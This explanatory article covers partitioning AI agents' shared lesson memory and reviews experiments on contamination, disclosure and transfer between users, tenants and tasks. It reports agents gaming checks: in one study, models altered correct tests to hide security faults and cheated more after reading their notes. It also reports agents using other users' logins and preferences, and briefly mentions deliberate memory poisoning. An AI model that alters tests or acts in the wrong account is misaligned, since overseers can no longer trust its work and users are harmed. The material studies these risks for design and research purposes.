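# Partitioning an Agent Lesson Store by Tenant, Task or Model Family

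## What a lesson store is and what it means to partition it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, calling tools such as a command line or a web browser and reading what they return. By default, nothing carries over when the task ends. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that spends an hour discovering a required build flag and has to discover it again in the next session. To avoid this, developers since about 2023 have had agents write down what they learn and read the notes before later work. Each note, called a lesson, is a rule, procedure or warning drawn from past work. A lesson store is the database or set of files that holds the lessons.

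*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) briefly traces the history of the practice. Reflexion (2023) had an agent write a critique of its own attempt and keep it for the next one. ExpeL (2024) drew insights from many training tasks at once, let a model vote them up or down, and deleted any whose count reached zero. Later systems store whole workflows or a growing playbook. Longer, packaged lessons are called skills. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) describes a skill as a reusable procedure that an agent can call later, in the form of code, instructions or a folder containing both.

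A store can serve one agent or many thousands. When many agents share a store, each lesson can help or harm all of them. Partitioning means dividing the store into parts and letting only a defined group of agents read and write each part. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens when a lesson reaches agents that did not write it.

### One lesson, from discovery to use

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on the source code repository for its billing service. The agent fixes a rounding bug and runs the test suite, a collection of small programs that check the code. The tests run in parallel, and eleven fail, none of them related to rounding. The agent reads logs, reinstalls libraries, and after forty minutes finds that one test creates a database table that the eleven failing tests read, so that test has to run first. The agent then runs the suite in file order, and every test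 passes.

The finding is now somewhere in a record of several hundred commands. A model, often the same one that did the task, reads the record and writes a rule from it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes such records as a mixture of reusable decisions, task-specific identifiers, temporary file paths and wordy tool output, of which only the decisions are worth keeping. The prompt can be simple. One in *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) supplies the command sequence from a successful coding task and asks for a single reusable workflow, without the one-off details. From the billing session, a model might write: "Run the test suite in file order, not in parallel. Later tests depend on a table that the first test creates."

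The billing lesson no longer names its repository. Some systems remove such names by design. Jayaram and colleagues at IBM Research have their software replace particular names with general ones, so that a named playlist becomes "a target playlist" and the lesson matches similar jobs elsewhere. Otherwise, a search would miss many of the cases where a lesson could help. But without the repository's name, the billing lesson reads as advice about test suites in general, even though its evidence comes from only one.

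Before storing the lesson, a careful system compares it with what the store already holds, then adds it, merges it, replaces an older rule with it or rejects it. *ReasoningBank* (2025) just appends new lessons. The stored item is usually a small record that contains more than the rule. GitHub (2026) gives an example from the memory system of Copilot, its coding assistant. An agent reviewing a change notices that the same version number appears in the client code, the server code and the documentation. It stores the rule that the three must match, the file and line where each number appears, and the reason, which is that a mismatch can break integrations in subtle ways. The file and line references are part of the lesson's provenance, the record of who or what wrote it and from which evidence.

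Some weeks later, another agent starts work on the billing repository, and the retrieval step selects lessons to show it. Copilot takes the most recent ones for that repository, while many research systems take the ones closest in meaning to the new task. The software then adds the selected lessons to the model's input. *ReasoningBank* puts them in the system instruction, which the model reads before the task. The agent runs the suite in order the first time and saves forty minutes. A Copilot agent would also open the cited lines, check that they still support the rule, and store a corrected lesson if they do not.

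Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes this cycle as two equations. In simplified form:

- action = π(input, R(M, input), goals)
- next M = U(M, input, action, feedback)

M is the store, R the retrieval step, π the model choosing what to do, and U the procedure that updates the store. M appears in both lines, so the store's contents affect what the agent does, which in turn affects what the store will hold. Suppose a developer removes the shared table. Agents that read the lesson keep running the tests in the slow order, and every run passes, which seems to confirm the lesson. No agent tries the parallel run that would show the rule is out of date. Du calls this self-reinforcing error and names a related risk, over-generalisation, in which an agent blindly applies a lesson from one context to another.

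### Three lines along which to divide

Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* defines a tenant as a customer of a service that several customers use, made up of users from one organisation, company or group. With a boundary between tenants, every agent at the billing company can retrieve the test-order lesson and no agent at any other company can. This helps a company whose tests are independent, because the lesson won't lead its agents to spend fifty minutes running tests in sequence that take four in parallel. The boundary doesn't keep the lesson out of the billing company's other repositories, whose tests may also be independent. GitHub uses a narrower boundary for this kind of knowledge. According to its documentation, Copilot uses facts about a repository only in that repository, but applies a user's personal preferences across repositories for that user alone.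 The test-order lesson is a fact about one repository, so GitHub's boundary fits it almost exactly.

A task boundary groups agents by the kind of work they do, regardless of tenant. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) keeps a separate memory bank for each domain of its benchmarks, while *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) pools 623 recorded successes from three different test environments. Under a task boundary, the billing lesson goes into a coding partition. An agent that processes invoices never reads it, so it doesn't conclude from it that invoices must be processed one at a time. But every other company's coding agents do read it, unless the store is also partitioned by tenant. An agent in the same company that writes deployment scripts may not see it, even though its scripts start the same test suite. Tasks can also be defined in more than one way, whereas tenants are defined by contract. "Coding",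 "Python" and "running tests" are all defensible partitions, and the lesson would reach a different group of agents in each.

The last of the three ways to partition the store is by model family, meaning models from one developer and lineage, such as Claude, GPT or Qwen. If a Claude agent wrote the billing lesson, only Claude agents read it. That seems purely harmful here, because the table dependency is a fact about the code and holds whichever model reads about it. A GPT agent in the same repository wastes its own forty minutes for no benefit. Partitioning by family makes more sense when the lesson is about the model. "Re-read a long file after editing it, because the last lines tend to go missing" is sound advice for a model with that habit, but other models would waste steps following it.

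Li classes written lessons as portable between models, unlike adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that work only with the base model they belong to. Portable here means that any of these models can read a lesson written in English. Whether the lesson improves a model's performance has to be tested by experiment. In practice, lessons are often split roughly by model family without anyone having chosen to do so. Jayaram and colleagues describe developers who run Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, on the same repositories while the lessons accumulate in each tool's own memory.

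A designer can also combine these ways of partitioning. With twenty tenants, four kinds of task and three model families, applying all three throughout the store would create 240 partitions, many of which would hold very few lessons.

### Separate stores and filtered ones

A partition can be implemented in two ways. In one, each group has its own database, and the agent's identity determines which database it connects to. In the other, all lessons share one database, each lesson is labeled with its group, and every search filters by that label. Microsoft describes the tradeoffs for document stores, and they also apply to lessons. Separate stores isolate the data, prevent one tenant's heavy use from slowing down another's, and make each tenant's costs easy to track. But they are expensive to run, and Microsoft advises against them for services with many small tenants. A shared store is cheaper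 and easier to manage, but every query must include the tenant's identifier. A service can combine the two approaches, and can also add a store that all tenants may read.

The label is necessary because search alone ignores permission. Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent* that retrieval systems rank by relevance, so a query about failing tests returns the closest match no matter who owns it. They propose returning an item only if it is relevant enough and the policy permits this user to have it. They attach the owner's label when an item enters the store, and they prefer to filter during the search. Filtering afterwards is just as secure but finds less. If the search fetches the ten nearest lessons and eight belong to other tenants, the agent gets two and misses a useful lesson of its own in eleventh place. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026)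 describes MemClaw, a live service whose search always filters by tenant.

In a common store, a programmer who leaves the tenant condition out of one query may expose every tenant's lessons to that query. The design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) cover this case: a system should check every access to every object, and should minimize the machinery that all users share, since each shared piece is a possible path for information between them. Information can also pass between tenants by paths other than search. A nightly job that merges similar lessons across the whole database can combine two tenants' rules into one, which may then carry either tenant's label, or both. This is presumably why Jayaram and colleagues want isolation to cover consolidation, publication, deletion and audit as well as retrieval. Microsoft advises putting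 one layer of code in front of the data and letting no other code query it directly.

A store can label its lessons without being partitioned. *Beyond Retrieval* records the environment and task behind every item in its pool for audits, but its search does not use those fields, so the labels don't keep any agent from retrieving a lesson.

### Disclosure and contamination

Boundaries guard against two harms, disclosure and contamination, which have little in common except that both occur when an agent retrieves a lesson from across a boundary. Disclosure harms the company that wrote the lesson. Suppose the distilled lesson had kept a file name that mentioned an acquisition the billing company had not announced. The secret would be out once an agent at another company retrieved the lesson, even if the agent ignored the advice. Contamination harms the reader, when an agent applies a lesson that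 is false or that is true only where it arose, and it can happen even if the lesson contains nothing private.

Saltzer and Schroeder similarly distinguished unauthorised release of information from unauthorised modification, and observed that an intruder can modify information without seeing it. Contamination is broader than unauthorised modification because it needs no intruder. The billing agent's lesson was true and the agent was authorised to write it, so checks on who may write do not catch it. Such checks do help against poisoning, the form of contamination in which someone deliberately plants a bad lesson.

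Removing names, files and customers from a lesson reduces the risk of disclosure but can make contamination worse, because readers also use those details to tell where the lesson applies. A tenant boundary limits both harms, which partly explains why it is the usual first choice. Task and model-family boundaries mainly limit contamination, although a company may also want to keep lessons from payroll work away from its other agents.

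Stopping outsiders from reading a partition protects the people whose work is in it, and stopping them from writing to it protects the agents that rely on it. A designer can set the two permissions separately, and commercial systems do. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes how a developer can attach up to eight stores to an agent's session, each either read-only or writable, and suggests a common read-only store of reference material beside a writable one for each user, team or project. Agents in every project can then use the common lessons but not alter them, so a bad lesson can enter that store only through whoever maintains it. Anthropic's stated reason for limiting write access is only that it makes the source of a store's growth easier to see. In Copilot, lessons about a repository can come only from the activity of people with permission to change its code, but people who can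 only read the code can use them too.

### What a boundary costs

When a store is partitioned, each partition has to learn the same lessons separately. If a lesson holds in k partitions and takes time c to discover, agents spend c once with an undivided store and up to k times c with a divided one. For the billing lesson, a boundary between tenants loses almost nothing, because the lesson is true in only one repository and wouldn't have helped any other tenant. But suppose a lesson holds for everyone, such as that a widely used payment provider's test server rejects requests for ten minutes after midnight. If 200 tenants' agents each spend forty minutes finding that out, they use about 133 hours to learn something that one of them could have shared after the first forty minutes. Researchers have measured gains from sharing lessons between users, which give some idea of the size of this loss.

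Partitioning can do worse than waste agents' time. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a team's agent learning from a painful failure never to copy one service's staging configuration (the settings for its test environment) to the live system. An agent in another partition that needs this warning may have to learn it from a second failure. The problem is worse for rare events, because a small partition may go years without one and have no lesson stored when it happens.

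Du finds both extremes unsatisfactory in systems where several agents work together, because fully shared memory leaks private information and fully private stores keep agents from sharing knowledge. One compromise is promotion, which means copying a lesson into a wider partition after it passes a test. Promotion reduces the work of maintaining lessons as well as discovering them. When the payment provider repairs its test server, somebody has to correct one promoted lesson instead of 200 separate copies.

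## Separating users and tenants: two experiments on shared memory

Within a single tenant, a service can also separate individual users. Two experiments from 2026 measured what happens when lessons pass between users. ShareMem, a memory system that appeared in September, was designed to capture the benefit of sharing, and its developers measured how large that benefit was. A few months earlier, *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had measured the harm by counting how often one user's reasonable request spoiled the answer to another user's.

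### Shared procedures and private preferences

ShareMem sorts what an agent learns into procedures and preferences. For example, the steps for ordering a drink through a delivery service are a procedure, much the same for everyone, while a particular customer's habit of taking extra ice is a preference. Procedures go into a pool that every user's agent can search, while preferences stay in a store open only to that user's agent. A shared procedure has blanks in place of specific values and lists the preferences that matter for the task, such as customisation or delivery time. The agent fills in the blanks from its user's records.

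*MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for agents in simulated environments. For example, a kettle's current location stays with the agent that found it, while the procedure of filling a kettle and then heating it can go into the common store. They report that agents completed more tasks than with isolated memory, including in room layouts that were new to the agents.

In ShareMem, a lesson reaches the shared pool in two stages. After a task, a model compares the new evidence with up to five similar lessons in that user's own collection and updates the collection if necessary. Only accepted changes go to the shared pool, where a second comparison leads to a separate decision. The developers' instructions forbid brands, prices, addresses and dates at both stages.

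Consolidating lessons locally before pooling them kept the pool small. On one set of coding tasks, this method ended with 40 lessons and scored 69.3 out of 100. When the developers fed raw sessions straight into the pool, it ended with 67 lessons and the score was 64.4. When they only ever added lessons, it ended with 462 and the score was 62.7. An agent retrieves at most five lessons for a task, so near-duplicates in a large pool may crowd out more useful lessons. The add-only version also extracted its lessons differently, so pool size may not explain the whole gap in scores.

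The developers tested the system on three benchmarks. In Mind2Web, an agent looks at recorded web pages and must choose the right element and action at each step. VitaBench 2.0 has 56 simulated users who want deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings. MemoryCode tests whether an agent writing code still follows conventions its user set in earlier sessions. The baseline, user-local memory, wrote lessons in the same way but showed each agent only the lessons from its own user.

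ShareMem beat this baseline on all three benchmarks with all four models tested, which came from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and Gemini families. On Mind2Web, the rate of correct steps rose from 43.1% to 47.2% with Qwen and from 40.7% to 43.1% with Gemma.

### Sharing helped users who lacked experience of their own

The most useful result for deciding how to partition a store comes from a follow-up experiment on Mind2Web with Qwen. The developers kept the same training demonstrations and 252 test tasks, and changed only which of 20 simulated users owned each one.

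In the first arrangement, one user owned all the demonstrations for a website and a different user got its test tasks, so no user had experience with the site they were tested on. Sharing added 4.10 percentage points to step success. In the second, the developers assigned tasks to users at random. About 50% of test tasks then went to a user who already had lessons from the same site, and the gain from sharing fell to 1.30 points. In the third, they divided each site's tasks evenly among users, which raised that share to 99%. Sharing then made no useful difference (-0.13 points).

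How much people lose when a boundary keeps them from using others' lessons depends on what they have already done. A user who works on the same few sites every day loses almost nothing by keeping a private store. Newcomers and people whose work keeps changing lose a good deal.

Without sharing, though, newcomers lose only part of the benefit of memory. In the first arrangement, where users had lessons only from other websites, private memory raised step success by 6 points, from 36.9% to 43.1%, and sharing then added another 4. General habits of web navigation seem to carry over from site to site, and a user can learn those alone.

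*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with newer models and harder tasks. The study combined five simulated users with seven agents, including Claude Code running Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 models, and gave them coding and spreadsheet work over three rounds. In one condition each user-agent pair had a private store, and in another all lessons went into one global store.

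On tasks that the same user and agent had attempted before, private and global memory each raised the pass rate by 12.3 points over no memory. On tasks that only a different user with a different agent had attempted, global memory raised it by 8.9 points and private memory by 1.6, which could be due to chance.

Private stores also each hold less when the same kind of work is spread over more people. With 100 users, agents with private memory had less than a quarter as much text to read per task as they did with five. At 100 users, private memory improved results by half a point over no memory, while the global store improved them by 7.3 points. Wang and colleagues ran each population size only once, so small differences between the sizes mean little.

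### Bad evidence and strict admission

The lessons in ShareMem's main Mind2Web test came from human demonstrations, which are mostly right. Agents in a working service learn from their own attempts, many of which go wrong. The developers therefore replaced the demonstrations, in steps, with records of the agent's own actions, including failed ones. When all the demonstrations had been replaced, ShareMem's step success had fallen by 5.90 points and user-local memory's by 1.53, which cut ShareMem's lead from 4.7 points to 0.3.

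The private stores in this test held only lessons from other websites, while the shared pool usually supplied lessons from the site the agent was using, so the result doesn't show that private memory is more robust to bad evidence. An agent probably relies more on a lesson about the page it is on. If so, the most useful lessons also do the most damage when they are wrong.

A service can try to keep bad lessons out. In another run, agents began with empty stores and learned only from attempts in which a minimum share of steps were correct. The developers raised that threshold from 50% to practically 100%. With private memory, step success fell from 37.3% to 34.7% because the stores received too few lessons. Only 23 attempts qualified, and the 20 users together kept lessons about roughly seven websites. With shared memory, step success rose from 37.9% to 39.0% at a threshold of 90%, then fell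 to 37.8% at the strictest setting.

A pooled store can therefore be more selective than a private one, since other users' good attempts make up for the ones it rejects. This argument for sharing has little to do with the amount of experience. It assumes that attempts can be scored correctly, but most workplaces lack the answer key that a benchmark has for every step.

### Putting preferences in the pool

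The developers also built a version that shared preferences as well as procedures, with several safeguards. Each preference was labeled with its owner, the instructions made the current user's preferences authoritative, and seven of the ten entries returned by each search came from the current user when enough existed. On VitaBench 2.0, the instructions forbade copying another user's values into a final action.

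Agents copied other users' preferences anyway. One ordered a hot milk tea because another user had once had it that way, although its own user's memory specified extra ice. Another booked a business-class ticket to Seoul for someone who should have flown economy. A third ended its function arguments with another user's suffix and left out the prefix its own user required.

In an audit of failed tasks where the agent had seen other people's preferences, three repeated model judgments agreed that the agent had misused those preferences in 3.5% of cases on VitaBench 2.0 and 3.4% on MemoryCode. The rate for Gemma on MemoryCode was 10.7%. A model also did the initial screening, and nobody measured how many cases it missed.

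These are small percentages of failures, and even smaller percentages of all tasks. But sharing preferences between users has little benefit. Wang and colleagues showed this by giving agents another user's personal memory while leaving the global lessons in place. The pass rate stayed about the same, but the agents went from satisfying around 90% of document preferences, such as file names and date formats, to about a quarter.

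A single global store kept 11% of preferences, no better than no memory. Wang and colleagues combined four kinds of partition: one for each user-agent pair, one for each user, one for each agent, and a global one. With their main lesson writer, this combination gained 15 to 16 points over no memory, compared with 11.5 for the global store, and kept about 90% of preferences. It was also the most expensive arrangement, at about $3.40 a task, compared with $1.77 for the global store and $0.60 for private memory. With 100 users, the global store scored slightly higher than the combination, although the difference could have been due to chance.

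### A reasonable request, reused

ShareMem could keep preferences separate because its benchmarks mostly present them as preferences. The problem in *No Attacker Needed* comes from requests that mix the user's own way of doing things into the work.

Suppose a hospital analyst asks an agent how many patients the hospital admitted last year, and adds that she means the past twelve months. The agent writes a matching database query and stores it. Later a colleague asks the same question, but means the previous calendar year. The agent reuses the stored query and returns a count for the wrong period. Both requests were sensible, and the colleague can't tell from the number that it is wrong.

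The "last year" convention is one of 34 that Yang and colleagues wrote by hand. They sort them into three types:

- Semantic contamination changes what a term covers. "Last year" belongs here, as does a request to count microbiology cultures as lab tests.
- Transformation contamination changes the form of the result. One user wants only "zero" or "nonzero" for a dashboard, and the next user, who needs a number, is told "nonzero" when the answer is 1.
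- Procedural contamination changes how the agent does the work. One user wants each patient counted once however many procedures that patient had, and the next user gets a different ranking of the most frequent procedures.

The experiment used two kinds of shared memory. The first was that of EHRAgent, a program that answers questions about hospital records by writing code. EHRAgent stores each past question with some background knowledge and the code that answered it. Yang and colleagues ran it on two public collections of hospital data, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second was the conversation history in a simulated Slack workspace, where one agent serves several people and can see all its past conversations with them.

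For each convention, the researchers chose up to three later tasks that it might affect, keeping only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the other user's convention. They then added the convention to memory and ran each task three times. Since the agent had succeeded without the convention, a failure suggested that the convention was the cause. The convention caused 60% of runs to fail on MIMIC-III, 71% on eICU and 57% on Slack.

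### Cleaning lessons before storage

Yang and colleagues then tried a sanitiser, a model that rewrites each interaction before it enters the shared memory. They instructed it to keep the core task, drop anything that reflected one user's local purpose, and store nothing if no safe version was possible. The table gives the percentage of contaminated runs before and after sanitising.

| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
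|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 | 60 → 41 |
| eICU | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 71 → 33 |
| Slack | 83 → 0 | 20 → 7 | 67 → 7 | 57 → 6 |

Some cells include only three conventions, so the differences between types are rough estimates. The gap between Slack and the hospital data is much clearer. Slack memory held only conversation, so nothing of the convention remained once the sanitiser removed the words. The hospital memory also held code, which the sanitiser left unchanged.

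In one case, a user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed, as an absolute value, and the agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The sanitiser deleted the words "absolute value" from the stored question, which made the entry look clean but removed a clue that might have led the agent to reconsider the code. When the next user asked for the plain change between the first and last readings, which was -1, the agent reused the code and answered 26.

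A more precise tool could find some conventions in code. Rounding is a single function call, and a redefinition of "recent" may be one condition in a query. But a procedural convention can shape the whole program, including how it counts and the order in which it joins tables, so there is no single line to delete. Yang and colleagues suggest storing a clean description of the task and having the agent write new code each time, which loses some of the time that memory was meant to save.

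Wang and colleagues cleaned each record of work earlier in the process by splitting it into a reusable part and a protected part, which they gave to separate writers. The writer that saw the protected material could write only to partitions belonging to that material's owner, regardless of how it interpreted the contents.

This worked very well for private facts. The researchers planted details such as names and addresses in the files that agents worked with, and at most 0.02% of their checks found one in a place that other users could read. It worked less well for preferences, which turned up in another user's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. Preferences are harder to recognise as private than a home address, because a habit of ordering sections in a certain way looks a lot like advice on writing documents.

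### How far the contamination rates carry

The rate of 57% to 71% comes from tests designed to provoke errors, so it does not mean that sharing spoils most answers. Yang and colleagues wrote conventions that would cause errors elsewhere, paired them with tasks they could spoil, and made the questions similar enough that the search would probably find those conventions. In the hospital tests, memory held only five entries and the agent retrieved four. The experiment measured how often the agent was misled by a bad lesson once it was in place, but not how often a working service puts one in place.

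The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model far behind those now in use. No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment on newer models, but two studies from autumn 2026 come close.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 past logins from 99 fictional users into one store and gave agents tasks in simulated apps. For 85% of the apps that a task required, searching the store returned another user's login, but agents seldom used one. DeepSeek acted in the wrong person's account in none of 60 runs when the stored notes read as records of earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they read as facts about the current user.

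The researchers then ran a harder test in which they replaced the user's own login for one app with a stranger's, without naming the owner. Seven agents, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, each used the stranger's login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. When the researchers restored the user's own login alongside the stranger's, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to none for Sonnet.

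Naming the owner in each note also cut misuse, from 92 of 305 runs to 1 when the notes were otherwise identical. A wrong name brought much of the misuse back, so the service has to take the name from the login session rather than let the model guess it.

An owner's name is enough to identify whose password something is, but it helps less with a convention. An agent that knows the analyst wrote the "last year" query still doesn't know whether her colleague means the same thing by that phrase.

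The experiment in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the hospital example, except that the lessons stayed with a single user. The researchers had Claude models repair outdated software tests, where updating the test was correct, and let them keep notes. They then gave the models 50 cases in which the test was correct and a safeguard was broken.

In the cases that involved a security weakness, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 altered the correct test to hide the fault in 77% to 80% of runs. Without memory, they did so in at most 15%. Over all 50 cases, Sonnet 5 altered the test in 82% of runs with its own notes and in under 1% with the full transcript of the earlier work. For that model, the problem came largely from condensing the experience into a rule.

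Newer models still carry lessons into places where they don't belong, though Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, may be an exception. On coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's went from 18% to 19%.

Partitioning the store by user would not have prevented any of this, because the writer and the reader worked for the same person. User partitions only block contamination from other people.

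### Whether the two results fit together

ShareMem found that sharing helps, while Yang and colleagues found that it misleads, but they measured different things. ShareMem's scores already reflect any harm from contamination on its benchmarks. Yang and colleagues started with tasks that the agent already got right, so memory could only make the results worse.

The two experiments can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose sharing raises success by 4 points, about the largest gain in the website test, and a convention that doesn't fit spoils 60% of the tasks it reaches. The gain disappears once such conventions reach about 7 in every 100 tasks that the agent would otherwise complete. If cleaning reduces the spoiled share to a third of the tasks reached, as on eICU, the threshold rises to 12 in 100. These figures give only a sense of scale, because the inputs come from different tasks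 and different measures of success, but they suggest that contamination need not be common to cancel the benefit.

Sharing helps most when users have no relevant lessons of their own. These users also have the least to check other people's lessons against, and their agents seem most easily misled. So and colleagues saw agents use wrong logins when the right one was missing. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in MIMIC-III, where the more complicated database made it hard for the agent to write its own code. The agent copied stored code more often there, and kept more of the transformation conventions after cleaning.

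The line between procedures and preferences also differs between the two experiments. ShareMem's rule would keep a preference for extra ice private and share the steps for ordering a drink. "Count each patient once" could be either, but it reads like a procedure, so a model sorting lessons might well put it in the shared pool. ShareMem's developers told their models to strip out concrete values, but that instruction wouldn't change this lesson, which contains none.

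Either someone who knows the work has to decide such cases, or the system has to learn from use. *MemoSync* (2026) takes the second approach and lets developers move a lesson from one session to a whole project, or limit an imported lesson to the current session. It becomes clearer where a convention applies as team members use it.

### Colleagues and competitors

Neither experiment included competing firms. Yang and colleagues had in mind an agent that serves a team or organisation, and ShareMem's users are invented people with tasks assigned by the developers. Some of the findings should still hold between tenants. An agent reuses a stored query because the new question looks similar, and that wouldn't change if the users had different employers.

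The website result may also carry over fairly well, because Mind2Web's users had little in common besides the websites. Two rival retailers whose agents book freight through the same public site are in much the same position. But a lesson about one retailer's internal stock database is unlikely to help an agent that will never see it, so the gain from sharing across firms should come mostly from tools that both use.

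Contamination is probably worse between firms than between colleagues. People in one organisation tend to agree on when the financial year starts and what counts as an active customer, so a colleague's convention is often the right one. Two firms share fewer of these conventions. A colleague who gets an odd number can also ask the previous user how they counted, while someone at another firm doesn't know about the previous user. Neither study measured any of this, but if it's right, the contamination rates among colleagues understate the problem for a store that serves many tenants.

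Separating tenants rather than users changes the risk of disclosure more than the risk of contamination. ShareMem treats the procedure in a lesson as safe to share, which is usually true among colleagues, but between competitors the procedure itself may be secret. The order in which an insurer's agent checks a claim, or the signals it uses to flag one as suspicious, can be worth more than any single customer's address. A lesson with names and prices removed would still reveal these details.

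Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their system. Each lesson belongs either to one user or to everyone, so the system cannot keep a secret within a team, as a tenant boundary would require.

A service also cannot leave the model to decide who sees what. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested agents shared by several people in one organisation and found that even the best models did not reliably restrict information to the users entitled to it. *GateMem* (2026) scored memory systems on 91 long episodes with several parties, and none did well at all three of the things it measured: being useful, controlling access and honouring deletion requests. A leak between colleagues is often an embarrassment, but a leak between rival tenants could end a contract. This is a reason to put the tenant filter in the search itself, although filters can fail too.

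Firms sometimes want to share. *CyberAId* (2026) proposes that banks and other financial institutions pool detection rules, attack patterns and agent skills while each keeps its customer data in-house. Smaller institutions would get defences they could not have developed alone. The case for sharing is unusually good here, since the same criminals attack all of these institutions and a bank gains little when another is robbed. FederatedSkill applies a similar idea to agents in general by having clients exchange edits to skills.

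*Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) notes that participants in such exchanges find it harder to tell useful knowledge from noise when they lack common concepts or a reliable way to evaluate results. Two banks, for example, may define a suspicious payment differently. ShareMem's admission test used a benchmark's answer key, but separate firms would have to agree on a substitute without showing each other their cases.

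Using simulated colleagues also leaves out the motives of real contributors. Every user in these experiments contributed honestly because the researchers wrote their parts. A real firm might withhold its best lessons while reading everyone else's, or plant a bad one for a rival's agents to find. Wang and colleagues say that a deployed system would need defences against deliberately misleading contributors, but they did not test any such defences.

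## Separating kinds of task: transfer tests and a poisoning test

A tenant boundary still lets all of one company's agents read the same lessons, whether they fix code, check invoices or book travel. A task boundary would give each kind of work its own lessons. Experiments from 2026 have found that lessons from one kind of work can make agents either worse or better at another, so a task boundary could block harmful lessons or useful ones.

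### Lessons that did harm in other work

*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 24 simulated business environments, such as a purchasing office and a court registry. Each has conventions that no model could know beforehand. For example, one company gives priority to customers with a certain sponsor status, and another has its own expiry date for invoices. In each environment, an agent works through five training tasks, writes a skill, and then attempts five new tasks that combine the same conventions in different ways. A program scores the answers.

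The agent can learn from the training tasks in several ways. With the fewshot method, it sees the correct answers and works out how to reach them. With the reflect method, it makes three rounds of attempts and sees only its scores. In the environments where they were learned, fewshot skills raised the average score by 5 to 16 percentage points, depending on the agent, and reflect skills raised it by 4 to 9.

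The transfer test used one environment from each of three domains: customer relations, enterprise resource planning (here, buying and receiving goods) and finance. An agent learned in one environment and then took the tests in all three, which gives a three-by-three matrix. Fewshot skills helped in the environment they came from but lowered the score in five of the six transfers to another domain. The worst loss was 5.0 points, when an agent used the finance skill for purchasing. Reflect skills did less damage. They raised the score in three of the six transfers, and their worst loss was 1.0 point.

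The experiment didn't quite test a boundary between business domains, though its results look like a good argument for one. Each domain had a single environment, so "same domain" always meant "same company". A skill from one finance company's environment might do just as badly in another finance company's, because the second company would have different conventions. If so, a partition for finance would be too wide to prevent the harm.

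A skill can hurt performance even in the environment where it was learned. In the court registry, a DeepSeek agent scored 48% without a skill and 40% with a fewshot skill. The agent had noticed that certain fees never appeared in the training answers, so it wrote a rule never to charge them. It also treated gaps of about 30 days between dates as a standard deadline. Both rules fitted the training cases, where the skill scored 74%, but they left out the jurisdiction, date and case status that the right answer depended on. Separating skills by task could not have prevented this, because the skill was used on the same kind of task it was learned from.

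Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, found larger losses within what sounds like one kind of task. They collected 382 workplace tasks from six professional roles, two of which, project manager and data scientist, use a skill for handling PDF files. They let the skill develop through work in one role and then tested it in the other.

The skill raised scores by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists when used in its own role, but lowered them by 4.8 to 7.5 points in the other role. Project managers mostly use PDFs to write summaries for executives, while data scientists extract data from them, and the skill had adapted to one purpose or the other. Partitioning by role would have separated the two groups, which a "PDF work" partition would have put together. The test covered only one skill and two roles, so it is unclear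 how often roles matter this much.

### Lessons that helped in other work

*Memory Transfer Learning* came to nearly the opposite conclusion about coding agents. Its experiment used six coding benchmarks, ranging from short programming puzzles to repairs in large repositories and machine-learning research. When an agent worked on one benchmark, its store held only lessons from the other five.

With GPT-5 mini, the average success rate rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, where a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The rate rose by 2.6 points with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 1.8 points with a Qwen coding model. These gains are modest, and some rest on very few tasks. The largest, 8 points on the machine-learning benchmark, is probably one extra solved task, since scores there change in steps of one twelfth.

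On tasks that the agent failed without lessons and solved with them, only 5.5% of the benefit came from a borrowed algorithm or solution strategy. Most of it came from working habits, such as reading the required output format first, making small edits and writing a quick test before submitting. One agent had learned from programming puzzles to write short tests directly on the command line, and this habit helped it repair a fault in Django, a widely used web framework.

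Lessons from other benchmarks even did better than the agent's own store. On three benchmarks, the mixed pool scored 63.0%, while ReasoningBank, which used lessons from the same benchmark, scored 60.1%. But the pool held 431 lessons and ReasoningBank only 97. In a separate test, scores rose as the pool grew, so size probably explains part of the difference.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, tested six pairs of domains from a benchmark that covers mathematics, information retrieval, software engineering, programming problems and office work. For each pair, one agent learned only in the target domain, while a second started with lessons from the source domain and then learned in the target domain. The second agent did better in all six pairs, by 2.6 to 5.1 points, averaging 3.9.

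Again, a single task can change a score a lot. On the programming problems, a gain of 2.56 points is one more problem solved. Still, if the source lessons made no difference and the pairs were independent, all six pairs would show gains only about once in 64 tries.

The agent that started with source lessons also had more experience in total, which may explain part of the gain. But this setup is closer to a designer's real choice than the matrix in *GDPevo*, where an agent had another domain's skill in place of its own. When a designer removes a task boundary, an agent keeps its own lessons and also gets everyone else's.

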